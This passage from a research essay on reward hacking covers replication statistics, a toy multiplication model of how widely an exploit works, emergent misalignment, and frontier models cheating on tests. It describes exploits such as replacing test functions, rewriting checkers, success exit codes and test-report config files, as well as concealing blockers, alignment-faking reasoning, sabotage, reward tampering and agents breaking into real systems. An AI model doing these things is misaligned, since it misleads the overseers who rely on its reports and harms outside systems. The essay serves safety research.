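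Those runs may have been too slow for the exploit to appear before they ended. At the lower learning rate, training needs about 2.3 times as many steps to move the weights equally far. An exploit that would have appeared at step 90 would then appear at about step 210, but the study's Qwen3-4B runs with this loophole averaged 193 steps. Still, changing one setting was apparently enough to keep a recurring exploit from appearing within the length of a normal run.

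### Runs that stayed honest

EleutherAI tried to produce hacking and failed. It built about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit, from inserting a particular comment to altering the inputs from which the checker computes the expected answers. It then applied reinforcement learning to Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion weights. In one example, the gap between the scores from the exploitable checkers and a secure one grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Even this gap overstates the hacking, because some of it came from genuine but faulty solutions that passed weak tests.

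One likely reason is that the exploits differed from problem to problem. Replacing run_tests() works on every problem in the coding environment, so each success strengthens a behaviour that will be rewarded again, but a special comment gets no reward on a problem whose checker has a different flaw. To hack widely, the model would have to learn a general tendency to look for flaws, and the Qwen models seemed less prone to generalise in this way. EleutherAI fine-tuned several models on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. Without being told to look for hacks, GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, exploited about 25% of the new problems, but Qwen 3 32B exploited fewer than 5%. When told to look for hacks, both managed about 35%, so Qwen could find the exploits about as well as GPT-OSS but seldom did so without the instruction.

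There has also been an apparent failure to reproduce the run_tests() result. A forum user who ran the published code without countermeasures reported almost no hacking. The discussion doesn't include an explanation, which could be a configuration error or an unlucky seed. Another user reported that the environment worked, but some of the rollouts in that run, up to step 70, came from a model that already hacked. The runs in *SimHack* are a much larger independent replication, so the exploit clearly recurs outside the original team's experiments, even if it doesn't appear in every attempt.

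*Countdown-Code* provides the strongest contrast. Its models had to combine given numbers to reach a target and write the answer in one file, but they also had access to the file that checked it. They could cheat by changing the target or by rewriting the checker to accept anything. Under reinforcement learning alone, only two of eight models learned to cheat. Qwen3-4B was among the six that did not, although it hacked in all ten of Wong and colleagues' runs on hard programming problems.

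The researchers then took the models that had stayed honest, fine-tuned them on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, and applied reinforcement learning. They had kept every solution that passed the checker, including about 1.2%, or roughly 190, that passed by cheating. Qwen3-8B now cheated in more than 80% of rollouts at its peak, much like Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated at all. When the researchers removed the cheating solutions and repeated the process with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its cheating stayed near zero, which showed that the few cheating examples had caused the behavior, rather than fine-tuning itself.

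The proportion of bad examples seems to matter more than their number. In a separate test, the researchers fine-tuned three small models on 2,000 solutions, 5%, 10% or 20% of which were cheats. Llama-3.2-3B then cheated about 80% of the time, even with only 100 bad examples, about half as many as in the larger set. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct cheated about 60% of the time after reinforcement learning alone, but levelled off at about 19% after fine-tuning on the set with 5% bad examples. The 95% of examples that were honest solutions may have moved it towards solving the puzzles properly.

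The starting point also affected which exploit appeared. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat without any examples, always changed the target to a number it could reach. After fine-tuning on the contaminated solutions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the checker. Both exploits were available to both models and earned the same reward. Training in this environment can therefore reach at least two exploits rather than a single hacking region, and small changes to the starting weights may decide which one it reaches.

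### What a count of runs measures

A small number of runs gives only a rough estimate of how often training leads to hacking. If each run has probability p of hacking, the chance that ten runs in ten hack is p^10, which is below 5% when p is less than 0.74. Ten hacked runs in ten therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is above 74%. The three hacked runs in three from the original experiment show only that it is above 37%. By the same reasoning, ten honest runs in ten show only that the true rate is below 26%, and showing that it is below 1% would take 299 honest runs in a row.

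*Countdown-Code* doesn't report any repeated seeds. From one honest run, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that a model would cheat on fewer than 95% of seeds, so any one of the six honest models might have cheated with another seed. But the six are unlikely to all be very prone to cheating. If each had a 60% chance of cheating, all six would stay honest only about 0.4% of the time.

These bounds apply only to new seeds with the same recipe and initial weights. Changing the learning rate, the set of problems or the pretrained model made a difference in these experiments, so the bounds don't cover those changes. For a claim about pretrained models in general, the ten runs of Qwen3-4B count as one observation, because they share a starting point. The eight models in *Countdown-Code* are closer to a sample of starting points, and two of them cheated. If they were a random sample, the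 share of models that cheat in that environment could be anywhere from 3% to 65%, but six of the eight are Qwen models with much of their history in common.

The ten hacked runs do establish that Qwen3-4B starts well inside the basin of attraction of the run_tests() exploit under that recipe. The seeds changed the order of the problems and every sampled response, yet all ten runs still reached the exploit. The basin must therefore be large compared with the disturbances that a seed causes. This is strong evidence that training does not reach such an exploit only by rare accident.

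Runs that share a starting point aren't independent draws from parameter space, so reaching the same exploit in all of them isn't evidence that the exploit occupies a large volume. They may all end up in the same region because they started from the same place, even if that region is small.

The training method makes the gap even wider. Wong and colleagues kept the model's original weights fixed and trained adapters, which are small sets of extra numbers that modify those weights. With the study's settings, the adapters contain roughly 66 million numbers, less than 2% of the number of weights in the model. These runs could therefore reach only a slice of parameter space with zero volume, like a sheet with no thickness in a room. Even if every model in that slice hacked, the exploit could still occupy almost any share of the whole space.

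## Exploits that work on many prompts

Replacing run_tests() works on every problem in the coding environment, whereas each of EleutherAI's exploits worked only where the checker had the matching flaw. These exploits differ in universality, the fraction of training prompts on which the same wrong response earns a reward. High universality might make an exploit easier for training to reach, but it does not necessarily mean that the exploit occupies a broad region of parameter space.

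### A controlled test with multiplication

*Wrong the Same Way*, by Michael Li, Rohan Pandey and Ray Chen, varies universality while holding almost everything else fixed. The task is to multiply two digits from 2 to 9, which gives 64 prompts. Every response is one of the 100 two-digit strings from 00 to 99, so the researchers could calculate the model's exact probability of giving each one at every step instead of estimating it from samples.

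For each problem, the checker accepts the right answer and one wrong string. At one extreme, every problem has a different wrong string, so each exploit works on only one of the 64 problems and has a universality of 1/64. At the other, the checker accepts the same wrong string, say 97, on all 64 problems, and the universality is 1. In both versions the checker accepts one of the 99 wrong responses to each problem, so counting its errors alone would not distinguish them.

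The model is a transformer with 101,706 weights. Li, Pandey and Chen first trained it to imitate a mixture of right answers, random strings and a 3% share of the accepted wrong strings. When reinforcement learning began, it gave the right answer 44.1% of the time, and its hack fraction (the probability that a rewarded response is wrong, averaged over the prompts) was 0.128.

### Training as a filter

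A standard result shows what would happen to the hack fraction if training neither favoured nor opposed the exploit. If training maximises expected reward minus a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(r/β), where r is its reward, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The right answer and the accepted wrong one both earn a reward of 1, so both are multiplied by the same factor and the ratio of their probabilities stays the same.

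For example, suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time, the accepted wrong answer 4% of the time and rejected answers otherwise. With β = 0.5, the best policy gives the right answer 77.6% of the time and the accepted wrong one 7.8% of the time. The exploit has become almost twice as common, but the hack fraction is still 1 in 11, because training has only moved probability from rejected answers to accepted ones in proportion to how common each already was.

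Under this filter baseline, neither universality nor the geometry of parameter space makes a difference, because the formula assumes the policy can choose its probabilities for each prompt independently. But a real network uses the same weights for every prompt, and training changes them in small steps.

### How prompts affect one another

On each prompt, a training step makes responses that score above the prompt's average more likely and the others less likely. With pass/fail rewards, the average is the pass rate, V, so an accepted wrong answer scores 1 − V above the average and a rejected one scores V below it. An answer's effect on training also depends on how often the model gives it to that prompt, since an answer it never gives has no effect.

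If every prompt had its own weights, these pushes would stay separate. With shared weights, a step that makes 97 less likely as the answer to 3 × 4 may also make it less likely as the answer to 7 × 8. In the simplest case, the model gives the wrong answer equally often on every prompt, and each prompt influences all the others equally. If the checker accepts the answer on a fraction u of the prompts, the average push is proportional to

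u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V.

Training then strengthens the exploit if its universality is greater than the pass rate and weakens it otherwise. The pass rate in this experiment started at about 0.475, so by this formula training would at first weaken an answer that worked on a quarter of the prompts and strengthen one that worked on three quarters. The threshold rises as the model improves, so training could strengthen an exploit early in a run and weaken it later. At a pass rate of 0.9, it would strengthen only an answer that worked on more than 90% of prompts.

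The real model is less uniform. The combined push from other prompts depends on how much of the wrong answer's probability falls on prompts that accept it, with more weight on prompts that influence one another strongly. Initial training had concentrated each wrong answer on the prompts that accept it, so when a quarter of the prompts accepted an answer, they held 68% of its probability. Li, Pandey and Chen also found that other effects of sharing weights were about as large as this one. A version of the formula that used the measured probabilities and influences correctly predicted the direction of the combined push in 70% of individual cases. The simple version was correct in 53%, little better than chance.

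### The exploit's fate

Training almost eliminated exploits when each wrong answer worked on a single prompt, but not when the same wrong answer worked on all of them. After 400 steps, the average hack fraction over ten seeds was 0.025 with the single-prompt exploits and 0.160 with the universal one. The model's true accuracy was 97.4% with the single-prompt exploits and 84.0% with the universal one.

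The rise in the hack fraction from 0.128 to an average of 0.160 is weak evidence that training amplifies a universal exploit. The ten runs ended with hack fractions between 0.02 and 0.56, five above the starting value and five below it. Without the highest run, the average would be 0.114, below the starting value.

Those figures come from the smallest learning rate that reached nearly the highest reward. The table gives the average change in hack fraction at every learning rate the researchers tried with Adam.

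| Learning rate | Each exploit works on one prompt | Exploit works on all prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 |
| 0.001 | −0.102 | +0.028 |
| 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 |
| 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 |
| 0.03 | +0.331 | +0.651 |

The universal exploit always did better than the single-prompt ones, but the learning rate determined whether either grew or shrank. At 0.003, the universal exploit grew in all ten seeds while the single-prompt exploits shrank in all ten. At 0.01, even the single-prompt exploits grew. A developer who watched only the reward would have had no warning, because with the universal exploit the final reward rounded to 1.000 at each of the three middle learning rates.

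In one of two controls, the researchers gave each prompt its own copy of the transformer, starting from the same weights. The effect of universality almost disappeared, and the hack fraction for the universal exploit fell by 0.090. So the universal exploit's advantage comes from sharing weights between prompts.

In the other control, all runs with the same seed started from the same weights, regardless of which prompts accepted the wrong answer, and the model initially gave that answer about equally often on every prompt. Training then suppressed the answer at every universality below 1. Even an exploit that worked on half the prompts gained no partial advantage, because the pass rate soon rose above one half and the rejections then outweighed the rewards. When all the prompts accepted the answer, its share changed little on average at the selected learning rate but rose by 0.439 at the next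 higher rate.

The results also suggest that universal flaws are worth fixing first. The researchers built a checker with both kinds of flaw and compared two repairs that removed equal numbers of accepted errors. Removing the universal flaw left the model with a true accuracy of 98.7%, compared with 90.9% after removing the 64 separate flaws. At the next higher learning rate, the gap was 38 percentage points. The difference between the two kinds of flaw also explains why strengthening the KL penalty reduced accuracy in the earlier experiment. Each exploit there worked on one prompt, and the penalty kept the model near the filter baseline, which prevented training from suppressing the exploits.

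The model is very small, and the researchers planted the exploits in its initial training, so we can't learn from the experiment whether universality helps a model discover an exploit. Each exploit was also a single fixed string, whereas a language model can apply the same trick in many different words.

### Exploits specific to one problem in real test suites

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studies exploits of this narrow kind in language models. MBPP is a set of short Python problems with about three tests each, and some wrong programs pass these tests. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 of the problems with GRPO, using five seeds and 400 steps, and compared the original tests with a far larger set. Zhang then repeated the experiment with two other small models.

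With the original tests, the share of rewards that went to programs failing the larger set was at its long-run level within the first few steps. It didn't grow over the run, and in one of the three models it declined. Some of these programs failed the larger set only because of faults in the tests, but in the Qwen model about 48% were wrong. The models made the same errors before training.

These results look more like the filter baseline than the suppression seen in multiplication. This may be because a wrong program for one problem is seldom an answer to any other. If the model never writes that program for other problems, training on them can't penalise it. Li, Pandey and Chen suggest that universality might explain why some studies find that training amplifies hacking and others don't, but nobody has measured universality in those studies.

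An exploit can come to dominate a policy's outputs even if it fails on some prompts. Zhao and colleagues saw their policy collapse into stock phrases that worked on most questions. The judge model from that run accepted the word "Solution" as a complete answer on about 69% of one set of general questions, so a model with an honest pass rate well below that could gain a lot of reward by always printing it.

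### Narrow and general misalignment

Research on emergent misalignment compares narrow and general solutions in the weights more directly. Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. The model might praise Nazis, for example, although nothing in the fine-tuning data did. The model is trained to imitate examples, so this isn't reward hacking, but similar misbehaviour has followed reward hacking in production training.

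In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) asked why models learn to misbehave in general when fine-tuned only to give bad medical advice. After ordinary fine-tuning, their model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. They then needed to find a narrow solution for comparison, one that gave bad advice only on medical questions.

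Adding good advice on other subjects to the training data didn't produce a model that gave bad advice only about medicine. When a sixth of the examples were bad medical advice, the model still became generally misaligned. At a dilution of 1 to 12, it was no longer generally misaligned, but it gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time. The researchers got a narrowly misaligned model by adding a KL penalty for changing the model's behaviour on questions from other subjects. That model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions.

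They trained narrow and general versions of three kinds of change to the model: a single vector added to its internal state at one layer, and two sizes of adapter at the same layer. To measure efficiency, they scaled each solution up and down and recorded its loss on the medical training data. The narrow solutions typically had to change the model more than the general ones did to reach their lowest loss, and that loss was still higher.

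To measure stability, they replaced each set of trained numbers, x, with

√(1 − ε²)·x + ε·y,

where y is random noise at right angles to x. If y is as long as x, this turns x through an angle without changing its length. With ε = 0.1, the angle is about 6 degrees. At every noise level, the loss rose more for the narrow solution than for the general one. Because the noise is proportional to the size of each adapter matrix, scaling one matrix up and the other down wouldn't affect the comparison. The test therefore avoids the main objection of Dinh and colleagues to measuring flatness.

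When the researchers removed the KL penalty and continued training, the models moved from the narrow solution to the general one and became generally misaligned. Restoring the penalty eventually made a general solution narrow again, so training could leave either solution. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) supports these findings. For one model and one subject, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tried 29 learning-rate schedules, and none produced a model that fitted the narrow data as well while staying better aligned in general.

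A model that misbehaves everywhere fits the medical data better than one that misbehaves only on medical questions, which is surprising because the data contain only medical questions. One explanation is that a narrow model has to identify a medical question before it misbehaves, and occasional failures to do so raise its loss sharply. The loss on an example is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives it. A model that always gives the bad answer a probability of 90% has a loss of 0.105. One that gives it 99% on most questions but 1% on the one in twenty it fails to identify has a higher average probability, 94.1%, but a loss of 0.24. However, language models are good at identifying medical questions, so they may not make this mistake often enough to explain the difference.

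This suggests that a model may learn to apply an exploit everywhere more easily than to apply it only where it works. But the general solution had an advantage that exploits often lack, because the medical data did not penalise misbehaviour on other subjects. In reinforcement learning, an exploit earns no reward on the prompts where it fails.

### Do harmful datasets lead to one region?

If many kinds of harmful training led to the same set of weights, general misalignment might occupy a region that is easy to reach from many directions. As evidence for this, *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour* reports that fine-tuning on different harmful datasets changed the weights in relatively similar directions. Blending the weights of two fine-tuned models also produced models that were coherent and broadly misaligned, so no barrier seems to separate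 the solutions.

All the models in a comparison like this start from the same pretrained weights, and fine-tuning doesn't move them very far. Solutions that are close together can easily be connected, however much of parameter space they occupy. Hoy and colleagues found a similar connection between honest solutions trained by two different methods, so such connections aren't specific to misalignment.

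The similarity may also depend on the format of the data. Soligo and colleagues report that different fine-tuned models converge on the same internal direction for misalignment, but *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found this convergence mainly between datasets written as advice or ordinary conversation. In one model, the directions for medical and financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. For medical advice and insecure code, the average was −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction increased them to 15.3%.

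They also found that misalignment was worst on prompts that the original model represented similarly to the fine-tuning data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance from that data and misalignment was −0.73, so "general" misalignment fades with distance. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment spread further between subjects when the model had already learned the task well, possibly because the model performs such a task with the same computations in every subject. Exploits could spread similarly, and the simulator in *SimHack* also needed an estimate of how far a hack on one problem spreads to others.

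### Problems with measuring misalignment

Several recent studies cast doubt on how well researchers can measure emergent misalignment. Most researchers use another language model to score answers to a few questions. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same answers with different judges and cutoffs and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a model on harmless data about unpopular aesthetic preferences and measured a rate of 5.9%. Small differences in these rates are therefore weak evidence that one model is more misaligned than another.

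Superficial features of the data can also produce large effects. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found that just 40 examples of good financial advice seemed to cure a misaligned model and stop it from relapsing. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers matched their lengths, further bad advice made the model misaligned again. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* finds that the length of the evaluation questions explains much of the disagreement about whether mixing in harmless data works.

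A single misalignment rate can also hide differences between models. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy. Of the pairs with identical rates on the usual questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible result. This makes it less likely that all the datasets lead to the same kind of misalignment. The average change in a model also ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, though each combination had only one seed.

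These problems have a limited effect on the work of Soligo and colleagues. Their comparisons of efficiency and stability used the training loss, which doesn't require a judge, and the difference between 40% and 0% misaligned answers is much larger than the variation between judges. The claim that training on any harmful dataset leads to the same region is more doubtful.

### From wide use to a broad region

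Li, Pandey and Chen's second control shows that universality can matter without any difference in volume. For a given seed, the network and starting weights were the same regardless of which prompts the checker accepted the wrong answer on. The set of weights that produce this answer on every prompt therefore had the same volume. But training moved a long way towards that set only when the checker accepted the answer on every prompt and the learning rate was high enough. Changing the checker changed the rewards, and with them the basin of attraction.

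Exploits that work on many prompts might still occupy more volume than narrow ones because they can be simpler. A policy that gives the same answer to every prompt is simpler than one that gives that answer to a single prompt and solves the rest, and earlier sections found some theoretical support for simple policies having large volumes. The noise tests on narrow and general misalignment suggest that general solutions also have more volume immediately around them, although random noise can miss the few directions that contribute most of a region's volume.

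A narrow exploit also adds less to the average reward. One that works on a single prompt out of 64 can raise it by at most 1/64. In the earlier free energy example, cutting the narrower exploit's advantage from 0.1 to 1/64 would raise the number of trajectories it needs from about 3,230 to about 26,000.

Training can still reach narrow solutions. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were safe and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual test questions. But when a prompt about being bored on a road trip was changed to be about a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. In another experiment, 90% of the training data was insecure code and the rest was ordinary helpful conversation. That model gave misaligned answers less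 than 0.4% of the time on the usual questions, but 25% of the time when told to format its answers as Python strings.

The fish recipes showed the model poison in one context and safe food in every other, and it learned to tell the contexts apart. Reinforcement learning provides a similar contrast when an exploit works on some prompts and fails on others. If the model can recognise where the exploit works, training can reinforce it there without the failures elsewhere suppressing it. Shared weights may therefore suppress such exploits less in a capable language model than in a small transformer that has trouble telling prompts apart.

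### Must an extreme exploit be specific?

An exploit that takes over the scoring process could work on many prompts. In *Countdown-Code*, a model that rewrote the checker to accept anything could do the same on every puzzle. Where many tasks share one scoring system, tampering with it could have a universality close to 1, higher than that of many ordinary exploits. Other exploits that score far above any honest output may work on only one prompt, if they depend on a reward model's error about that prompt.

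An attack that works in one environment may fail in another, because the scoring code can be in different files, have different permissions or run on a separate machine. A general tendency to look for the scoring code could still be useful in all of them, even if no single response worked on every prompt. GPT-OSS 20B similarly applied what it had learned from some of EleutherAI's exploits to others.

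Failed attempts at tampering would make training less likely to reinforce it. By the simple formula, if tampering succeeded in 30% of environments, training would discourage it once the model passed more than 30% of tasks without tampering. Securing most environments could then protect the few that remained vulnerable, unless the model learned to recognise those.

A large enough reward could reverse this. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a pass rate of 0.475, one prompt that accepts an exploit can't outweigh 63 that reject it. But if the exploit earned more than about 30 times the normal reward on that one prompt, training would reinforce it overall. GRPO largely prevents this by rescaling the rewards within each group. A single success among 16 rollouts gets an advantage of at most about 3.9, however large its reward, while the 63 rejections would total about -60 if the exploit appeared once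 on each prompt.

An extreme exploit could work on every prompt and still be absent from every training run because the model almost never tries it. Working on all 64 prompts instead of one increases an exploit's exposure at most 64-fold, which helps little if its base rate is one in a billion. Such an exploit might not appear until something else made the model more likely to try it.

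## What frontier models show about common and extreme exploits

Frontier models, the most capable ones companies build, are trained on far more varied tasks than the models in these experiments. Few people outside the companies can repeat the training or examine the weights, so most evidence is about how often finished models use exploits. This evidence can show whether training reaches an exploit, but not how much of parameter space the exploit occupies.

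### Flattery

Sycophancy is the mildest of these exploits, and models from many companies show it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared how 11 models and humans responded to people's accounts of their own behaviour. The models endorsed the users' actions about 50% more often than the humans did, even when users described manipulating or deceiving someone. Participants in the study's experiments also rated the sycophantic answers as better and trusted them more, so a reward based on what users like will tend to favour flattery.

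*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg et al., 2025) tested how ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini models responded when their answers to mathematical and medical questions were disputed. The models changed their answers in 58% of cases, with rates between 56% and 63% for each company's model. But about three-quarters of these changes corrected a wrong answer. The models switched to a wrong answer in only 15% of all cases, which is a better measure of harmful sycophancy.

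On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and encourage their doubts and impulsive decisions. It began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the results of the usual tests were good, and none of those tests measured sycophancy.

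Changing the rewards was therefore enough to make a widely used model noticeably more flattering. The flattering policy must have been easy to reach from the existing one, and flattery had been less visible before only because another reward counteracted it.

### Looking up answers and cheating on tests

Developers often build coding tasks from bugs already fixed in public projects. They reset a copy of the project to just before the fix and reward the model if its fix passes hidden tests. If the copy still contains the project's later history, the model can look up the official fix instead of working one out.

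In *Coding or Cheating*, Gui (2026) tested whether models would look for the answer when it wasn't available. Gui gave nine models 20 tasks from three large projects (Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM) and ran each model three times per task. The test environment had no network access and no later project history, and its files were read-only, so the models couldn't tamper with tests. Nearly every model still tried to find the answer. Some searched the project's history or tried to download the fix. Others looked for deleted versions in the version-control system's internal storage, or searched the whole disk for hidden tests or a newer copy of the source.

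The table counts the FFmpeg and LLVM tasks on which each model made at least one such attempt. It excludes one build-system task, where inspecting the installed software was reasonable.

| Model | Tasks with an attempt, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.7 | 8 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | 3 |
| MiMo v2.6 Flash | 3 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 0 |
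| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 |

Some of these counts may be too high. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, one task is included only because the model listed system directories, which an honest programmer might also do.

Gui interprets the behaviour as a shortcut that the models learned in training environments that leaked the answer. The study compares finished models, so it can't confirm this, but the pattern fits what the smaller experiments found about difficulty. The models usually began with an honest attempt and searched for the answer when that stalled, and they rarely did so on easy problems. In one run, GLM-5.3 Flash recalled that an official fix existed and tried to download it. When that and several other searches failed, it worked out a fix by analysing the code.

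Anthropic tests its models on coding problems that they can pass only by cheating. Claude Mythos Preview cheated 37.5% of the time, or 20.0% when the prompt discouraged it, according to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the model's results. The older Claude Opus 4.6 cheated 45.0% of the time, or 37.5% when discouraged. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, the discouraging prompt reduced Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6 cheated more with it (31.6%) than without it (24.0%).

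METR (2026), which tests frontier models, detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model exploited faults in the testing setup, obtained answers it wasn't meant to see and tried to conceal what it had done. METR's estimate of how long a software task the model could handle ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated the cheating.

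A model can also hide a failure. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) that, in two tests, these models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to not mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". It would count as an exploit if training had rewarded reports that merely looked successful.

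### Hacking in production training

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied how cheating begins, which tests of finished models don't show. They used coding environments from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable to three exploits. A program could exit early with a code that signalled success, return an object that counted as equal to anything, or add a configuration file that made the testing software report failures as passes. The researchers described these exploits to some models in the prompt and trained others on synthetic documents that mentioned them, so that those models already knew about the exploits when reinforcement learning began.

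The models learned to hack, and other behaviour worsened at about the same point in training. When the researchers asked one model about its goals, about half of its responses included reasoning about pretending to be aligned. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code about 12% of the time. Safety training on chat-style prompts made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

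This broader misalignment resembles the effect of fine-tuning on harmful examples, but hacking doesn't inevitably cause it. Adding a line to the training prompt saying that hacking was acceptable reduced misalignment by 75–90%, even though the models hacked more than 99% of the time. Different weight settings can therefore produce models that use the same exploits equally often but differ greatly in other ways.

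The researchers told the models about the exploits, so the experiment doesn't show how soon a model would discover them unaided. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) used the same three exploits with four open models of 7 to 14 billion weights. All four learned to hack within 500 steps, even when only the synthetic documents mentioned the exploits. Telling the models in the prompt not to hack delayed and reduced hacking but didn't prevent it.

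The favoured exploit depended on the starting model. After training on the documents, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B mostly made the program exit early, while Qwen2.5-Coder 14B mostly added the configuration file. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B adopted the early exit later and used it less often. All the exploits earned the same reward, so these differences must come mainly from the models and perhaps from chance. *Countdown-Code* found a similar split between rewriting the checker and changing the target.

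Golechha, Black and Bloom's *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reproduced part of MacDiarmid and colleagues' result outside Anthropic's training environments. The broader misalignment is therefore less likely to depend entirely on something peculiar to Anthropic's training.

Production training also leads to exploits that nobody described to the model. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training in February 2026. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also learned to exploit a reward for honesty by adding too many disclaimers. Anthropic returned to earlier weights and changed the environments before continuing, evidently because it expected the model to relearn these habits otherwise.

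By spring 2026, reward hacks and misconfigured environments were appearing faster than Anthropic could filter or fix them. In April the company froze changes to its production environments for about a month and flagged problems in more than 10% of them. That figure counts environments rather than rollouts and includes tasks that were simply broken, so it doesn't measure how often models hacked. Still, it means a frontier model can encounter loopholes in a substantial part of its training, and Anthropic admits that human reviewers dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms.

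### Tampering with the reward and attacking other systems

In 2024, researchers could get a model to tamper with its own reward only rarely, and only after training it on milder exploits. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) first rewarded a model for agreeing with users' political views, then for flattery in tasks with tools, and then for altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. In the last environment, which they used only for testing, the model could edit the code that computed its reward.

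After this training, the model edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials. In 7 of those, it also changed the tests that might have revealed the edit. The figure of 8 in 33,000 quoted earlier seems to refer to these cases. A model not trained on the curriculum never edited its reward in 100,000 trials. Retraining the first model not to use the milder exploits made tampering less common but didn't eliminate it.

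The researchers never rewarded the model for tampering in the last environment, so the 45 cases give a base rate of about 0.14%, before any reinforcement of tampering. Qwen3-4B started with a lower rate for the run_tests() exploit, 0.09%, and still learned to hack in all ten runs. If the researchers had rewarded tampering, 5,120 rollouts would have contained about seven examples to reinforce. For the model without the curriculum, the rate was below 0.003% with 95% confidence, so the same number of rollouts would probably have contained none. At least in this experiment, learning ordinary exploits made an extreme exploit common enough that training could easily have found it, when it would probably have missed it otherwise.

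Denison and colleagues designed their environments to lead towards tampering. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi et al., 2026) instead used 80 of Anthropic's real training environments. Models had hacked some of these in earlier training runs, and reviewers had found the others hackable. Qi and colleagues trained a large model on all 80, then tested it in simulations where another language model generated the results of its actions.

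Anthropic reports that the trained model would tamper with its reward function and give advice on making biological weapons if that would satisfy a grader. It also tended to break out of its simulated sandbox, the isolated system meant to contain it, and attack other simulated systems. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less.

OpenAI uses the term "reward-seeking" for a model that represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Such a model has a reason to try any exploit it can think of, including ones that training has never reinforced, so learning to seek reward could raise the base rates of many exploits at once. Turner predicted that ordinary training wouldn't spontaneously lead models to pursue reward directly. Qi and colleagues chose their environments because they were hackable, so their result doesn't refute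 that prediction. But the loopholes had arisen in real training environments, so whether the prediction holds depends heavily on how well companies remove them.

Extreme behaviour has also occurred outside simulations. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an incident in which OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, over several days. The agents coordinated the attack through a message board they weren't authorised to use. OpenAI later built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would attack anything beyond its permitted target. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did.

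Anthropic has described four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models were doing security exercises in which they had to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret information. They had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. In the case that most concerned Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository and used credentials from a computer that installed it.

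These incidents show that trained models will sometimes take extreme actions to complete a task. They happened in tests, not training, so they aren't examples of gradient training discovering an exploit. The models never pursued anything beyond the exercises, and one stopped when it realised that its target was real.

### Why an extreme exploit may be rare

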